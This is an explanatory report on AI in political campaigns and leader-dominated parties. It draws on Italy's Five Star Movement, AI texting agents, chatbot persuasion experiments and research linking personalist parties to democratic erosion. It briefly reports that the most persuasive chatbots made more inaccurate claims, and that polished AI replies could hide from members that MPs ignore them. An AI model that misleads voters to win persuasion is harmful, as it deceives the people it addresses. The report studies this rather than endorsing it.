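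Podemos members could in theory force a vote on a proposal of their own if 10 per cent of members, or 20 per cent of local groups, supported it within three months. With about 487,000 members, 10 per cent meant nearly 49,000 people, more than three times the 15,264 who had helped write the party's election manifestos. No proposal had succeeded more than four years after the party introduced the procedure. A developer who helped set up the platform told Gerbaudo that the leadership had set the threshold too high because it feared losing control.

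Podemos did have one close contest, in early 2017, when its leadership split. Iglesias's proposals for the party's direction won 41.6 per cent, against 39.1 per cent for those of his deputy, Íñigo Errejón. As in the Five Star Movement, members had a real choice when two leaders backed different options.

The German Pirate Party went further in giving members control. Its software, LiquidFeedback, let members develop proposals together and lend their vote on a topic to someone they trusted, who could pass it on. But everyone could see how everyone else had voted, which is hard to reconcile with a secret ballot, so parties have mostly used such systems for non-binding votes. Internal quarrels and a lack of leadership also limited what the Pirates achieved with it.

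*Two Variants of the Digital Party* (Deseriis, 2020) distinguishes the centralised "platform party", which has a charismatic leader, from the "networked party", where proposals and leaders can emerge from the members. Both types have struggled to turn local discussion into national decisions.

### What carries over to AI

Rousseau was a voting and record-keeping system that did not canvass voters or write campaign messages. It replaced congresses and much of a party headquarters, while local activists kept running street stalls. The Five Star Movement is therefore weak evidence of whether leaders would stop listening to volunteers once AI did the volunteers' work.

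The Five Star Movement shows what can happen when a party puts its decisions and records in one place. Grillo's power came from control of the party's name, the Casaleggios' from control of the membership list and the software, and Conte's partly from running the process that abolished Grillo's post. In a party that relies on AI, people could fight over all of these, as well as the voter database and the instructions given to the model. For example, someone would have to decide which members' complaints an AI summary should include.

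AI could fix some of Rousseau's practical faults. A language model could sort 6,223 proposals in hours and reply to every comment, and Team Mirai's chatbot already turns voters' suggestions into draft amendments. But AI would not make an MP introduce a member's bill. Automatic replies could also make it harder for members to notice when MPs ignore them. On Rousseau, members could see that most comments went unanswered, but a polite, detailed reply from a chatbot might persuade them that an MP had read their comment.

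Both breaks also depended on people whom the software had not replaced. MPs withheld money from the Rousseau Association, and Conte had become well known as prime minister before he challenged Grillo. Members could vote against the founder partly because someone else was ready to lead the party. If AI let a leader manage with fewer prominent colleagues, members who still had the right to vote might rarely have another leader to vote for.

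## How much campaign work AI does and how well

A leader can manage with fewer people only if AI does their work well enough. The best evidence so far comes from the 2026 American campaigns, where consultants and candidates of both parties used AI for voter contact, fundraising, messaging, research and coordinating volunteers.

Under the task framework of *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, a chatbot that answers a voter's text message substitutes for the volunteer who would have typed the reply, while software that summarises a canvasser's notes augments the canvasser's work. A candidate's job of deciding whether to attack a rival is largely unchanged.

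Augmentation can also eliminate jobs. If AI lets one writer produce as many emails as three, a campaign with three writers can send three times as many emails or let two of the writers go. According to the chapter, the effects therefore depend on competition, regulation and how organisations adopt AI, as well as on what the technology can do.

### How many campaigns use AI

Most American campaign professionals now use AI. Hindustan Times reports that 83 per cent of strategists and consultants surveyed by their trade body, the American Association of Political Consultants, said they used it regularly. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 64 per cent of Republican consultants used it daily, against 49 per cent of Democratic consultants. The Decoder's *US campaigns now run on AI at nearly every step* cites a survey by the newsletter Anchor Change that put daily use among strategists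 at 87 per cent, so the result clearly depends on whom a survey reaches. These surveys measure how often people use AI rather than how much work it does, so a consultant who has a chatbot edit one email a day counts the same as one who uses it to talk to thousands of voters.

Democrats have been slower partly because their voters are more sceptical of AI and unionised campaign workers worry about their jobs. The Democratic National Committee has barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though it allows Google's Gemini. Yet Democrats have put more money into campaign technology. The American Prospect compares Higher Ground Labs, a progressive fund that has invested $50 million since 2017, with the Republican-aligned Startup Caucus, which has announced a single investment of $50,000 since 2022. Several of the best-documented AI texting programmes are also Democratic.

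### How an AI texting agent works

Campaigns have sent mass text messages for years, often through platforms on which volunteers answered the replies. In 2026 some campaigns gave that job to AI agents. Descriptions by CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* and KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* show how the process usually works:

1. The campaign gives the vendor its website, speeches, press releases and anything else it wants the agent to know. The agent draws only on this material, which reduces the risk that it invents a policy.
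2. A person usually writes and sends the first message.
3. If the voter replies, the AI takes over. Convos, one of the vendors, has its agents introduce themselves briefly and ask a question.
4. The agent answers each reply. At Vector Political, a Democratic firm, a second AI system checks the answer for errors first.
5. Convos' software gives the voter a score from 0, for someone who despises the candidate, to 100, for someone ready to work for the campaign.
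6. The campaign receives the full transcript, a summary and the score, and decides whom to contact again.

AI replaces the volunteer who used to type the replies and take notes. People still choose the material, write the opening message and decide what to do with the results. The transcripts go straight to the campaign, so headquarters can learn things about a neighbourhood that it once had to ask a local activist about.

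AI texting can also create work for people. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, planned to have human phone bankers follow up on the AI conversations. He personally called voters whom the software scored as strongly opposed to him and everyone who complained about the chatbot.

The market was still small in 2026. Convos had worked with ten campaigns the year before and had reached about half of its target of 100 campaigns when KERA News reported on it. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, paid $170,000 to a similar company, Daisychain. Some older texting firms refused to adopt the technology. Josh Justice, who runs the texting platform Peerly, considers it unethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters, and Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win fears that people will trick a chatbot into saying something horrific in a candidate's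 voice. Both men sell competing products, but the risk Rifkin describes is plausible.

Most voters ignore the messages. Vector told CBS News that it had sent more than 3 million texts, which led to more than 35,000 conversations:

35,000 ÷ 3,000,000 = 0.012, or 1.2 per cent.

Parsi's campaign did slightly better, with about 400 conversations from 23,000 texts, or 1.7 per cent. Vector says between 5 and 10 per cent of people respond in some way, but many of those replies are probably requests to stop. It also says 10 to 20 per cent of those who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, though they may send only a few texts in that time.

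### What the persuasion experiments found

A 1.2 per cent conversation rate could still be useful if those conversations often changed people's minds. Two large studies published in December 2025 tested how much a conversation with a chatbot can change a person's views.

In the first study, published in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to chat by text with an AI system that promoted one of the leading candidates, and measured their support on a 100-point scale before and after. More than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, according to Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026). The chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards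 him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, questioned before their own elections in 2025, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points.

A voter can come to like a candidate more without deciding to vote for her. About one in 25 of the Americans reported a change in how they intended to vote, compared with about one in ten of the Canadians and Poles, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. A third of the effect on the Americans remained a month later.

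*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the second study, published in *Science*, tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. In it, 76,977 people in Britain each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. After a month, 36 to 42 per cent of their effect remained.

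Models were most persuasive when told to supply plenty of information, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, which suggests that detailed personal data on voters is less useful for persuasion than campaigns often assume.

But the more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81 per cent of all the models' claims as accurate. When the researchers told one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, and almost 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because a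 model told to make things up was no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce many claims runs out of true ones. A campaign that restricts its agent to approved material may avoid some of these errors, but the agent will probably be less persuasive.

### How AI compares with skilled people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters included four world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

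| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters coached with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The canvassers' experience was in talking to people, but they had to type, so the result doesn't show that AI would beat them on a doorstep.

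The AI won mainly by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Campaign agents send short text messages, and an agent that writes a sentence or two at a time is closer to the slowed-down AI than to the one that outperformed the canvassers. Even software that only matched the canvassers would be an attractive replacement, because the study paid them £140 an hour and software could hold thousands of conversations a day.

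When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A conversation in January would therefore do very little for a candidate in November, though one in the last week of the campaign might do more.

Changing someone's mind is also different from getting them to act. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The increase came mostly from people who already supported the cause. Supplying facts about the issue, the best way to change opinions, was the least effective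 of eight strategies for getting signatures.

AI may therefore be better at mobilising a party's supporters than at converting its opponents. That would make its work more like that of party volunteers, who have traditionally found supporters and got them to the polls. But AI that persuades people to sign a petition may not persuade them to vote, because signing takes about a minute and voting can mean a journey and a queue.

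### What the texts could have changed

The *Nature* result gives a rough ceiling for Vector's texting. If one in 25 of its 35,000 conversations changed how someone intended to vote, the total would be

35,000 ÷ 25 = 1,400 people,

or about one for every 2,100 texts. For Parsi's 400 conversations, the same calculation gives 16 people.

The true number is probably lower than 1,400. Researchers paid the participants in the experiment, who talked to the chatbot for about six minutes, while a voter who gets an unexpected text can stop after one reply. People who answer a campaign's texts may already support the candidate. The effect also fades, and if only a third of the 1,400 still felt the same way a month later, fewer than 500 would be left. The opposing campaign may be texting too. But the number could be higher than 1,400 if Vector's voters were easier to persuade than Americans choosing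 between Trump and Harris. At the Canadian and Polish rate of one in ten, it would be 3,500.

In a hypothetical congressional race with 300,000 voters, one percentage point is 3,000 votes. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so 1,500 switchers move it by a point. If one in every 25 conversations produces a switcher, the campaign needs 37,500 conversations. At Vector's conversation rate, that takes about 3.2 million texts, or nearly eleven per voter. Even if one in every ten conversations produced a switcher, the campaign would need more than four texts per voter.

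Voters' attention is therefore the scarce resource. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. In their experiments on 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos and campaign advertisements once people were paying attention. Including the cost of getting that attention, they estimated $48 to $74 per voter persuaded by chatbot and $100 by the usual methods. But a campaign can buy more advertising far more easily than it can find more people willing to talk to a chatbot. These estimates predate the strongest current models, though a better model mainly makes voters more likely to accept a message once they receive it.

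### What canvassers achieve on the doorstep

The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested human canvassing under more realistic conditions. In a study published in 2016, 56 canvassers visited 501 voters in Miami. They talked with some voters for about ten minutes about prejudice against transgender people, and with others about recycling. The voters had agreed to answer surveys, but nobody paid them to listen to the canvassers. Those who had discussed prejudice were more accepting of transgender people, and still were three months later.

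The canvassers used deep canvassing, in which they listen without judging and exchange personal stories with the voter. *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the in-person version the gold standard for lasting attitude change on divisive topics, but notes that it is expensive and can't reach everyone. Vector says it has trained its texting agent to deep canvass. This may not help much in text, because in the *Science* experiments, models told to deep canvass were less persuasive than models told simply to be persuasive.

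In 2018 Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that ordinary campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. Most voters stayed with their party. Contact did affect votes in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels don't help people choose.

Canvassers persuade few voters in a general election, so AI has little human persuasion to replace there. They matter more for raising turnout, and research has long found face-to-face visits more effective for this than mail and phone calls (Northeastern Global News, 2026). AI persuasion may matter more in primaries, in which American parties choose their candidates. A leader who could cheaply sway a primary could remove a disloyal legislator without many local activists to campaign against her.

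Campaigns have automated voter contact before. In an experiment described by J-PAL's *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?*, recorded calls cost only about five cents each but didn't raise turnout or win support for a candidate. Unlike recordings, AI agents can respond to voters, and conversation made AI more persuasive in the *Science* study. But this can only help if voters reply instead of deleting the message.

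The 2026 campaigns haven't shown whether AI outreach wins votes. Vector and Parsi's campaign reported how many people replied, but not how those people voted compared with similar people who received no texts. A proper trial would randomly divide a list of voters into three groups, have AI text one and volunteers text another, leave the third alone, and check official turnout records. Offer-Westort and colleagues brought the research closer to real conditions by testing a deep-canvassing chatbot on social media, but they studied prejudice against transgender people, not support for a candidate.

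### Fundraising

AI mostly helps fundraisers write faster and find donors. Tech for Campaigns, a group that works with Democrats, says AI cut the time it spent drafting fundraising appeals by a third in the 2024 campaign. Products such as Quiller write emails and texts, and DonorAtlas collects information on potential donors. The National Republican Senatorial Committee uses AI to identify new small donors.

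Cutting drafting time by a third doesn't by itself replace fundraisers. A team that spent 30 hours a week on drafting now spends 20, and its manager can either send more appeals or employ fewer people. Candidates still phone large donors themselves.

The canvasser study suggests that AI could take over more of the work of asking for donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Human fundraisers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with a neutral chat, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. When participants had another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect. Regular giving matters more to parties than a single donation because they can plan around it. Participants were giving away a small windfall,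 and people may be more careful with their own money.

### Messaging and advertising

Advertising is the most visible use of AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found at least 220 ads with AI-generated content in the 2026 campaign. One showed James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, wearing a dress and singing about transgender children. Hindustan Times reports that campaigns and outside groups spent more than $137 million airing such ads, 88 per cent of it on the Republican side. A later count in Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) put the total at $187 million.

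Most of that money paid for airtime, so it is a poor measure of how much work AI did. AI replaced some of the actors, camera crews and editors who would otherwise have made the ads, and Republicans say it made the ads cheaper and easier to produce. Push Digital Group, a Republican firm, uses AI to generate hundreds of versions of an ad. People still choose the target and the attack, and decide whether to run the finished ad.

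Everyday campaign material seems to contain much less AI content. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) ran detection software on websites, emails and posts on X from a sample of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. The software identified 7.6 per cent of the texts and 6.1 per cent of the images as AI-generated, and the share rose over the period. Challengers used somewhat more AI content than incumbents. Candidates almost never told voters they had used AI; the researchers found a notice on one website and on none of 505 sampled posts with apparently AI-generated images.

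These figures are probably too low, because detectors often miss text that a person has edited. They also leave out work that voters never see. Gueorguieva and colleagues identified 129 candidates who had reported paying for AI tools, mostly for outreach and organisation, and the detection software found no AI content from 48 per cent of them.

The parties differ little in this material. Republican candidates scored only about 5 per cent higher than Democrats on the researchers' measure of AI content, whereas Republicans and their allies paid for nearly all the AI ads on air. Democrats seem to object more to showing AI than to using it. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist who trains campaigns to use AI, told the *New York Times* that if voters dislike AI, campaigns in both parties won't boast about using it to draft emails or edit videos.

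German parties used AI in similar ways in the 2025 federal election, but on a smaller scale. According to The Decoder, the CDU in North Rhine-Westphalia gave its staff a chatbot called Conrad to help draft press releases and social media posts. The SPD, the Greens and the Left Party also used AI as a writing aid, and the liberal FDP and the Left Party used it to edit images. The far-right AfD made graphics and some video clips with it. In December 2024 the CDU, CSU, SPD, Greens, FDP and Left Party promised to label AI-generated images, video and audio, and not to use deepfakes to make opponents appear to say things they hadn't said. The AfD and the left-wing populist BSW did not sign. In these examples the parties used AI for office work, and none is known to have handed its conversations with voters to a chatbot.

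### Research and software

AI has probably replaced more human work in research than in any other campaign function. American Bridge, a Democratic group that investigates opponents, used AI to vet about 250 Republican candidates. Republicans use a platform called Aaru, which creates groups of simulated voters and polls them. Axios reports that this is much faster and cheaper than ordinary polling. Another tool, EyesOver, scans millions of social media sites a day for changes in opinion.

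Simulated polling uses no interviewers or real voters, so it misses the same things as a simulated focus group. A strategist still has to decide whether to believe the results.

Saikat Chakrabarti, a Democrat who ran unsuccessfully for the House in California, had three employees use AI to write replacements for nearly all of his campaign's paid software, including its voter-outreach apps. Campaigns have long depended on outside technology firms. Three people with an AI coding tool could make a party less dependent on those firms, though more dependent on the company that supplies the AI. They could do the same for a rebellious branch or a new party, as Team Mirai's engineers have shown in Japan.

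### Volunteers and staff

AI has not replaced the volunteers who knock on doors so far. Swing Left, a progressive group, has its canvassers record a voice memo after each conversation. AI software analyses hundreds of these memos to show the campaign what voters care about. In the task framework, AI augments the canvassers and substitutes for the organiser who would have read their notes.

This pattern helps explain why experts seem to disagree about jobs. David Nickerson, a political scientist at Temple University, predicts that AI "will definitely displace people in all parts of the electioneering industry". AlterNet's *Political operatives are weaponizing a new tool that could reshape elections forever* (2026) reports that he expects a handful of people to do what took dozens two years earlier. Wilson calls campaigning "a people business" and thinks AI frees campaigns from busywork so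 they can spend more time with voters. The Democratic strategist Paul Begala doubts that AI can replace a candidate and a campaign manager when they have to decide what to do.

But Nickerson's examples, analysis and surveys, are office work, and he too thinks campaigns need people to inspire voters, build trust and win over local opinion leaders. Wilson and Begala mostly describe other tasks. Their real disagreement is about how much voter contact AI will take over. Wilson's optimism looks weakest there, because texting agents already hold conversations that volunteers used to hold, even if few voters answer.

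Zohran Mamdani's campaign for mayor of New York is the best recent argument for human canvassers. By its own count, it had about 100,000 volunteers by the time he won in November 2025. He defeated Andrew Cuomo, a former governor with far more support from wealthy outside groups. The campaign clearly thought volunteers were worth recruiting when AI tools were cheap and widely available. It is less clear how many votes the volunteers won, because a candidate who excites people attracts both volunteers and voters. Most candidates can't recruit nearly that many people, and they have the most to gain from AI that could do volunteers' work.

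The 2026 evidence therefore suggests that AI threatens the jobs of writers, analysts and designers at headquarters sooner than those of canvassers. This is not very reassuring for parties where paid staff had already taken over much of the members' work. Researchers should be able to check Nickerson's forecast, because American federal campaigns must report what they spend on salaries. They could compare the payrolls of campaigns in similar races in 2022 and 2026 to see whether those that bought the most AI employed fewer people or simply sent more messages.

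## Whether leader-dominated parties weaken democracy

If AI leaves party leaders with fewer people who can refuse them, the damage to democracy depends on what those people would have done. The political scientists Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright argue that the elites of a leader's own party are the best protection against an elected leader who wants too much power. Personalist parties lack both the incentive and the capacity to restrain such a leader, according to *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (2024), a summary of their book from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

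Elected leaders have become a bigger threat to democracy than generals. In the 2010s, 64 per cent of the democracies that broke down fell to power grabs by their own leaders and the rest to coups, according to CNAS's *Democracy under Threat* (2023). A president who wants to pack the courts or scrap a term limit usually needs votes in the legislature. The opposition will probably vote no, so the result depends on the president's own side.

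Senior members of a personalist party have little reason to oppose their leader. He tends to fill senior posts with relatives and loyalists, who could not easily win office without him. They also find it harder to act together. Ministers who have worked together for twenty years know which colleagues can keep a secret and will follow through, but a legislator in a new party who moves against the leader may find that nobody follows. *Personalism in Democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2021) adds that leaders who rise through a party's lower ranks learn to negotiate and may come to value democratic rules more.

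Party elites also influence what voters will tolerate. Most people don't have time to study constitutional law, so they rely on politicians they trust to tell them whether something is wrong. In Kempf's interview *Erica Frantz Says Personality Parties are Democracies’ Latest Threat* (2026), Frantz gives the example of Boris Johnson, the British prime minister whose Conservative colleagues turned on him over social gatherings held during the Covid lockdowns. Conservative voters could see that people on their side thought he had gone too far.

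### How the index works

To test the argument, Frantz and colleagues scored the leaders of the world's democracies from 1991 to 2020 on ten indicators. Eight of them describe the leader's career before taking office:

- whether the leader founded the party that backed them
- whether they had held a national appointed post, such as a ministry, with that party
- whether they had held national elected office with it
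- whether they had held a position in the party organisation
- whether they had held a local appointed post with it
- whether they had held local elected office with it
- whether they had spent more than ten years in a party at least 44 years old
- whether they had ever held office as an independent

The other two are expert ratings, one of how far the party serves the will of a single leader and the other of how far the government portrays its leader as an extraordinary person.

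The eight career indicators help avoid a circular argument. If researchers called a leader personalist because he had packed the courts, they would necessarily find that personalist leaders pack courts. Nothing a leader does in office can change whether he founded his party. Frantz thinks research on populism often has this problem. In Turkey, she says, experts became more likely to call Recep Tayyip Erdoğan a populist as he did more harm to democracy.

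The two expert ratings lack this protection, and Frantz and colleagues warn that the one about the leader's image may partly reflect propaganda. That rating doesn't dominate the index, though. When they left out any one of the ten indicators, the new scores still correlated at 0.95 or higher with the originals.

Nobody can observe personalism directly, so the researchers treat it as a hidden, or latent, quantity. They estimate it from the ten indicators, much as an examiner estimates ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. The equation is

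E(Y | θᵢₜ) = g(δⱼ + βⱼθᵢₜ).

Here θᵢₜ is the personalism of leader *i* in year *t*, and Y is the leader's value on indicator *j*. The number δⱼ sets the expected value for a leader of average personalism, and βⱼ measures how sharply the indicator separates more personalist leaders from less personalist ones. For yes-or-no indicators, the function g turns the sum into a probability. Personalism scores average about 0, with a standard deviation of about 1.

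Founding a party has a β of 2.46, nearly the highest of the ten indicators. For a yes-or-no indicator, each extra point of personalism multiplies the odds by e^β, so a leader who scores one point higher has about 12 times the odds of having founded the party. Having held office as an independent has a β of 0.54, so one extra point multiplies those odds by only 1.7.

Having founded the party is a strong sign that a leader dominates it, partly because founders usually choose the party's first candidates and officials, and nobody has been in the party longer than they have. Voters also know little about a founder's party apart from its leader. In the data, founders became about 1.2 per cent more dominant with each year in power, while leaders chosen by an existing party did not.

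Two Venezuelan presidents show how the scoring works. Carlos Andrés Pérez, in power from 1989 to 1993, came from Democratic Action, one of the country's oldest parties. Hugo Chávez, a former army officer, won the 1998 election with a party he had created. The last three rows give their average ratings and scores.

| | Chávez | Pérez |
|---|---|---|
| Founded the party that backed him | Yes | No |
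| Long career in an established party | No | Yes |
| Public office before becoming president | None | Minister, legislator and an earlier term as president |
| Party serves one leader's will | 3.3 | −1.2 |
| Portrayed as an extraordinary person | 3.1 | −2.1 |
| Personalism score | 2.55 | −1.34 |

A high score is a warning sign, but some leaders who get one still respect the rules. Chávez and his supporters came to dominate every branch of government, and the researchers count Venezuela as a dictatorship from 2005. His predecessor, Rafael Caldera, had also founded a party to win the presidency and scored 1.30, but he left office at the end of his term.

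### What happened under personalist leaders

The simplest comparison is between leaders who founded their party and those who did not. Frantz and colleagues define democratic erosion as a drop in a country's democracy score to at least 10 per cent below the level the leader inherited.

| | Founded the party | Did not found it |
|---|---|---|
| Average democracy score (0 to 1) | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Leaders who presided over erosion | 8.9% | 2.9% |
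| Leaders in office when democracy collapsed | 12.5% | 3.9% |

Founders were about three times as likely as other leaders to preside over either outcome, but roughly nine in ten founders avoided each. The last row includes some leaders whom soldiers overthrew, such as Evo Morales in Bolivia in 2019, so it is a poor measure of how many leaders destroyed democracy themselves.

Founders tend to win in countries where democracy was already weaker. The researchers therefore adjusted for the state of democracy and of the party system when each leader took over, and compared leaders within the same country. After these adjustments, one extra point of personalism raised the risk of erosion by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Their graph of the adjusted data shows a smaller effect. In it, the risk rises from just over 1 per cent a year for a leader who scores −1 to about 2.2 per cent for one who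 scores 1. If those risks stayed constant, the chance of erosion over eight years in office would be about 8 per cent for the first leader and 16 per cent for the second.

A one-point increase in personalism also raised the yearly risk of outright democratic collapse by about 1 percentage point, even after the researchers accounted for populism. The effect on slower decline was small. After the same adjustments for starting conditions, each additional point was associated with a democracy score about 0.015 lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

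The book argues that personalist parties damage democracy by weakening state institutions, because leaders with such parties are more likely to succeed in dismantling the limits that legislatures, courts and civil servants place on them. *How Personalist Parties Undermine State Capacity in Democracies* (Li and Wright, 2023) offers separate evidence on the civil service, arguing that these leaders make public administration less impartial. The study found no effect on a state's ability to raise taxes or control its territory, so these leaders seem to harm fair treatment rather than government in general.

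Term limits are a good test of whether a party can refuse its leader, since other ambitious politicians in the party usually gain when the leader has to leave office. *Party Institutionalization and the Removal of Presidential Term Limits in Latin America* (Kouba 2016) makes this kind of argument about Latin America between 1990 and 2013, where presidents with well-established parties faced colleagues who could block a change to term limits. President Nayib Bukele faced no such obstacle in Nuevas Ideas, the party he created, and El Salvador changed its rules to let him serve again.

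Personalism also seems to increase polarisation, the division of society into hostile camps. In most of the models, polarisation rose more under leaders with higher personalism scores. The estimate was not statistically significant in one model that compared leaders within the same country, but it was in another that allowed for the previous year's polarisation. Polarisation matters because people who fear the other side may forgive abuses by their own.

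The effect on voters' values is less certain. The book claims that personalist rule weakens supporters' commitment to democratic norms. *Personalist ruling parties in democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by the same researchers and Jia Li, found no effect on citizens' support for democracy, according to Penn State's *Graduate student Jia Li and Prof. Joe Wright published in Democratization*. Both could be true if people still say they support democracy but become more willing to excuse their own leader.

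### Trump and the Republican Party

Donald Trump is a harder case for the index because its most informative indicator is whether the leader founded the party, and the Republican Party dates from 1854. Other indicators do apply to him, since he had never held public office or spent years working his way up in the party. Experts also rate each party again at every election, so the index can register a leader taking over an old party.

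Some Republicans restrained Trump after the 2020 election. Officials in Georgia refused to overturn Joe Biden's victory there, and Vice President Mike Pence refused to block the count in Congress. But after Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol in January 2021, Frantz says, leading Republicans one by one endorsed the claim that the election had been stolen, and Republican voters then heard from politicians they trusted that nothing was wrong.

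Shortly before Trump's second inauguration, Frantz and colleagues wrote in Politico's *Republicans Saved Democracy Once. Will They Do It Again?* (2025) that Republicans would bear the main responsibility for protecting American democracy. In an earlier article on Michigan State University's website, they warned that personalist parties are most dangerous when they also hold a legislative majority. By late 2025 Wright was most worried about the security forces. In the interview *Prof. Wright* (Gultasli), he described the immigration agency ICE as a militarised internal force that a president could use to seize ballot boxes, though he thought federalism still offered some protection.

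The Republican case supports the claim that party elites matter, because the outcome in 2020 depended on a few of them. It also suggests that an old party with experienced politicians can lose its independence. However, some of the party's changes began before Trump led it. Its rhetoric became much more populist between 2008 and 2010, when he was still a television personality.

### Whether digital technology favours personalism

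Frantz and colleagues also reported that new technology was helping personalism to spread. This finding is the closest to the worry about AI, but their test measured digital repression, not campaigning. Digital repression here means how far a government monitors, censors or shuts down social media, filters or shuts down the internet, or sets up alternatives it controls.

In data from 2000 to 2020, countries with more digital repression in one year tended to have more personalism in the next. One standard deviation more repression predicted an increase in personalism of 0.04 standard deviations in a comparison of all countries, and 0.19 in an analysis of changes within each country. Personalism did not predict later repression, which is some evidence that repression came first.

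The link also appeared in several other statistical models, but all of them used the same index. Only the index's two expert ratings can change while a leader stays in office, and the researchers warn that the rating of the leader's image may overlap with propaganda and digital repression. Repression also did not explain the rise of personalism in Turkey and Venezuela, perhaps because it had happened there before the data begin.

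Even if the finding is right, it is about what governments do to the internet once they hold power, which is very different from a party using chatbots to answer voters' texts. Frantz does think campaign technology matters. She argues that leaders once needed branches all over the country to win a national election, whereas Bukele built his following on social media and created a party mainly so that he could run. But she calls this a hunch and knows of no research on why parties in particular have become more personalist.

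### Whether weak democracies choose such leaders

Voters may turn to a party's founder because democracy is already in trouble. In El Salvador, two parties had dominated politics for decades without controlling violent crime, and many voters had given up on both by the time Bukele ran in 2019. *Why Strongmen Win in Weak States* attributes the success of such leaders more broadly to the corruption, crime and fragile institutions that many new democracies failed to overcome. On this view, such a country might have lost its democracy under another leader too.

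Comparing leaders within one country partly answers this objection, because it removes lasting differences between countries, such as a history of military rule. But a crisis just before an election can still distort the comparison. A corruption scandal, for example, might destroy the old parties, bring a founder to power and leave the courts too discredited to resist him. Anyone using the index would then blame the founder for some of the damage the scandal had done.

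Voters mostly had not asked for democratic backsliding in the countries where it happened. In *Misunderstanding Democratic Backsliding*, Carothers and Hartnett (2024) examined twelve cases, including Hungary, India, Turkey and the United States. Inequality had been falling in eight of the twelve in the five years before the crucial election. The winner's campaign had specifically promised systematic attacks on democratic limits in only three, the Philippines, Brazil and the United States. Carothers and Hartnett concluded that the main problem was a failure to restrain ambitious leaders. That fits Frantz and colleagues' argument, although courts, the press and opposition parties can also restrain leaders.

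### Charisma as a rival explanation

A party might also fail to restrain its leader because he is popular, even if its elites are experienced and independent. Hollyer, Klašnja and Titiunik (2023) model this formally in *Charismatic Leaders and Democratic Backsliding*. In the model, a leader tries to grab power, and the party must decide whether to remove him. If it removes him, democracy is safe, but the party faces the next election without its main appeal to voters. If it keeps him, the power grab may succeed.

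The party keeps its leader if

D × [(1 − σ) + σρ₁ − ρ₀] > (1 − σ)κ.

D is how much worse the opposition's policies would be for the party, and σ is the chance that democracy survives the power grab. The party's chance of winning the next election is ρ₁ with the leader and ρ₀ without him, and κ is how much the party would lose if democracy ended. The left side is what the party gains by keeping the leader, and the right side is the loss it risks.

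Suppose democracy has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, D is 1 and κ is 1.5. The risk on the right side is then 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30. Without its leader, the party has a 40 per cent chance of winning.

- An ordinary leader would raise that chance to 45 per cent. Keeping him is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.16, so the party removes him.
- A charismatic leader would raise it to 70 per cent. Keeping him is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.36, so the party lets him go ahead.

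The party's elites are the same people in both cases. If the two parties' policies were closer together, so that D fell to 0.5, keeping the charismatic leader would be worth only 0.18 and the party would remove him too. Polarisation therefore makes a popular leader more dangerous, because it gives his party more reason to keep him.

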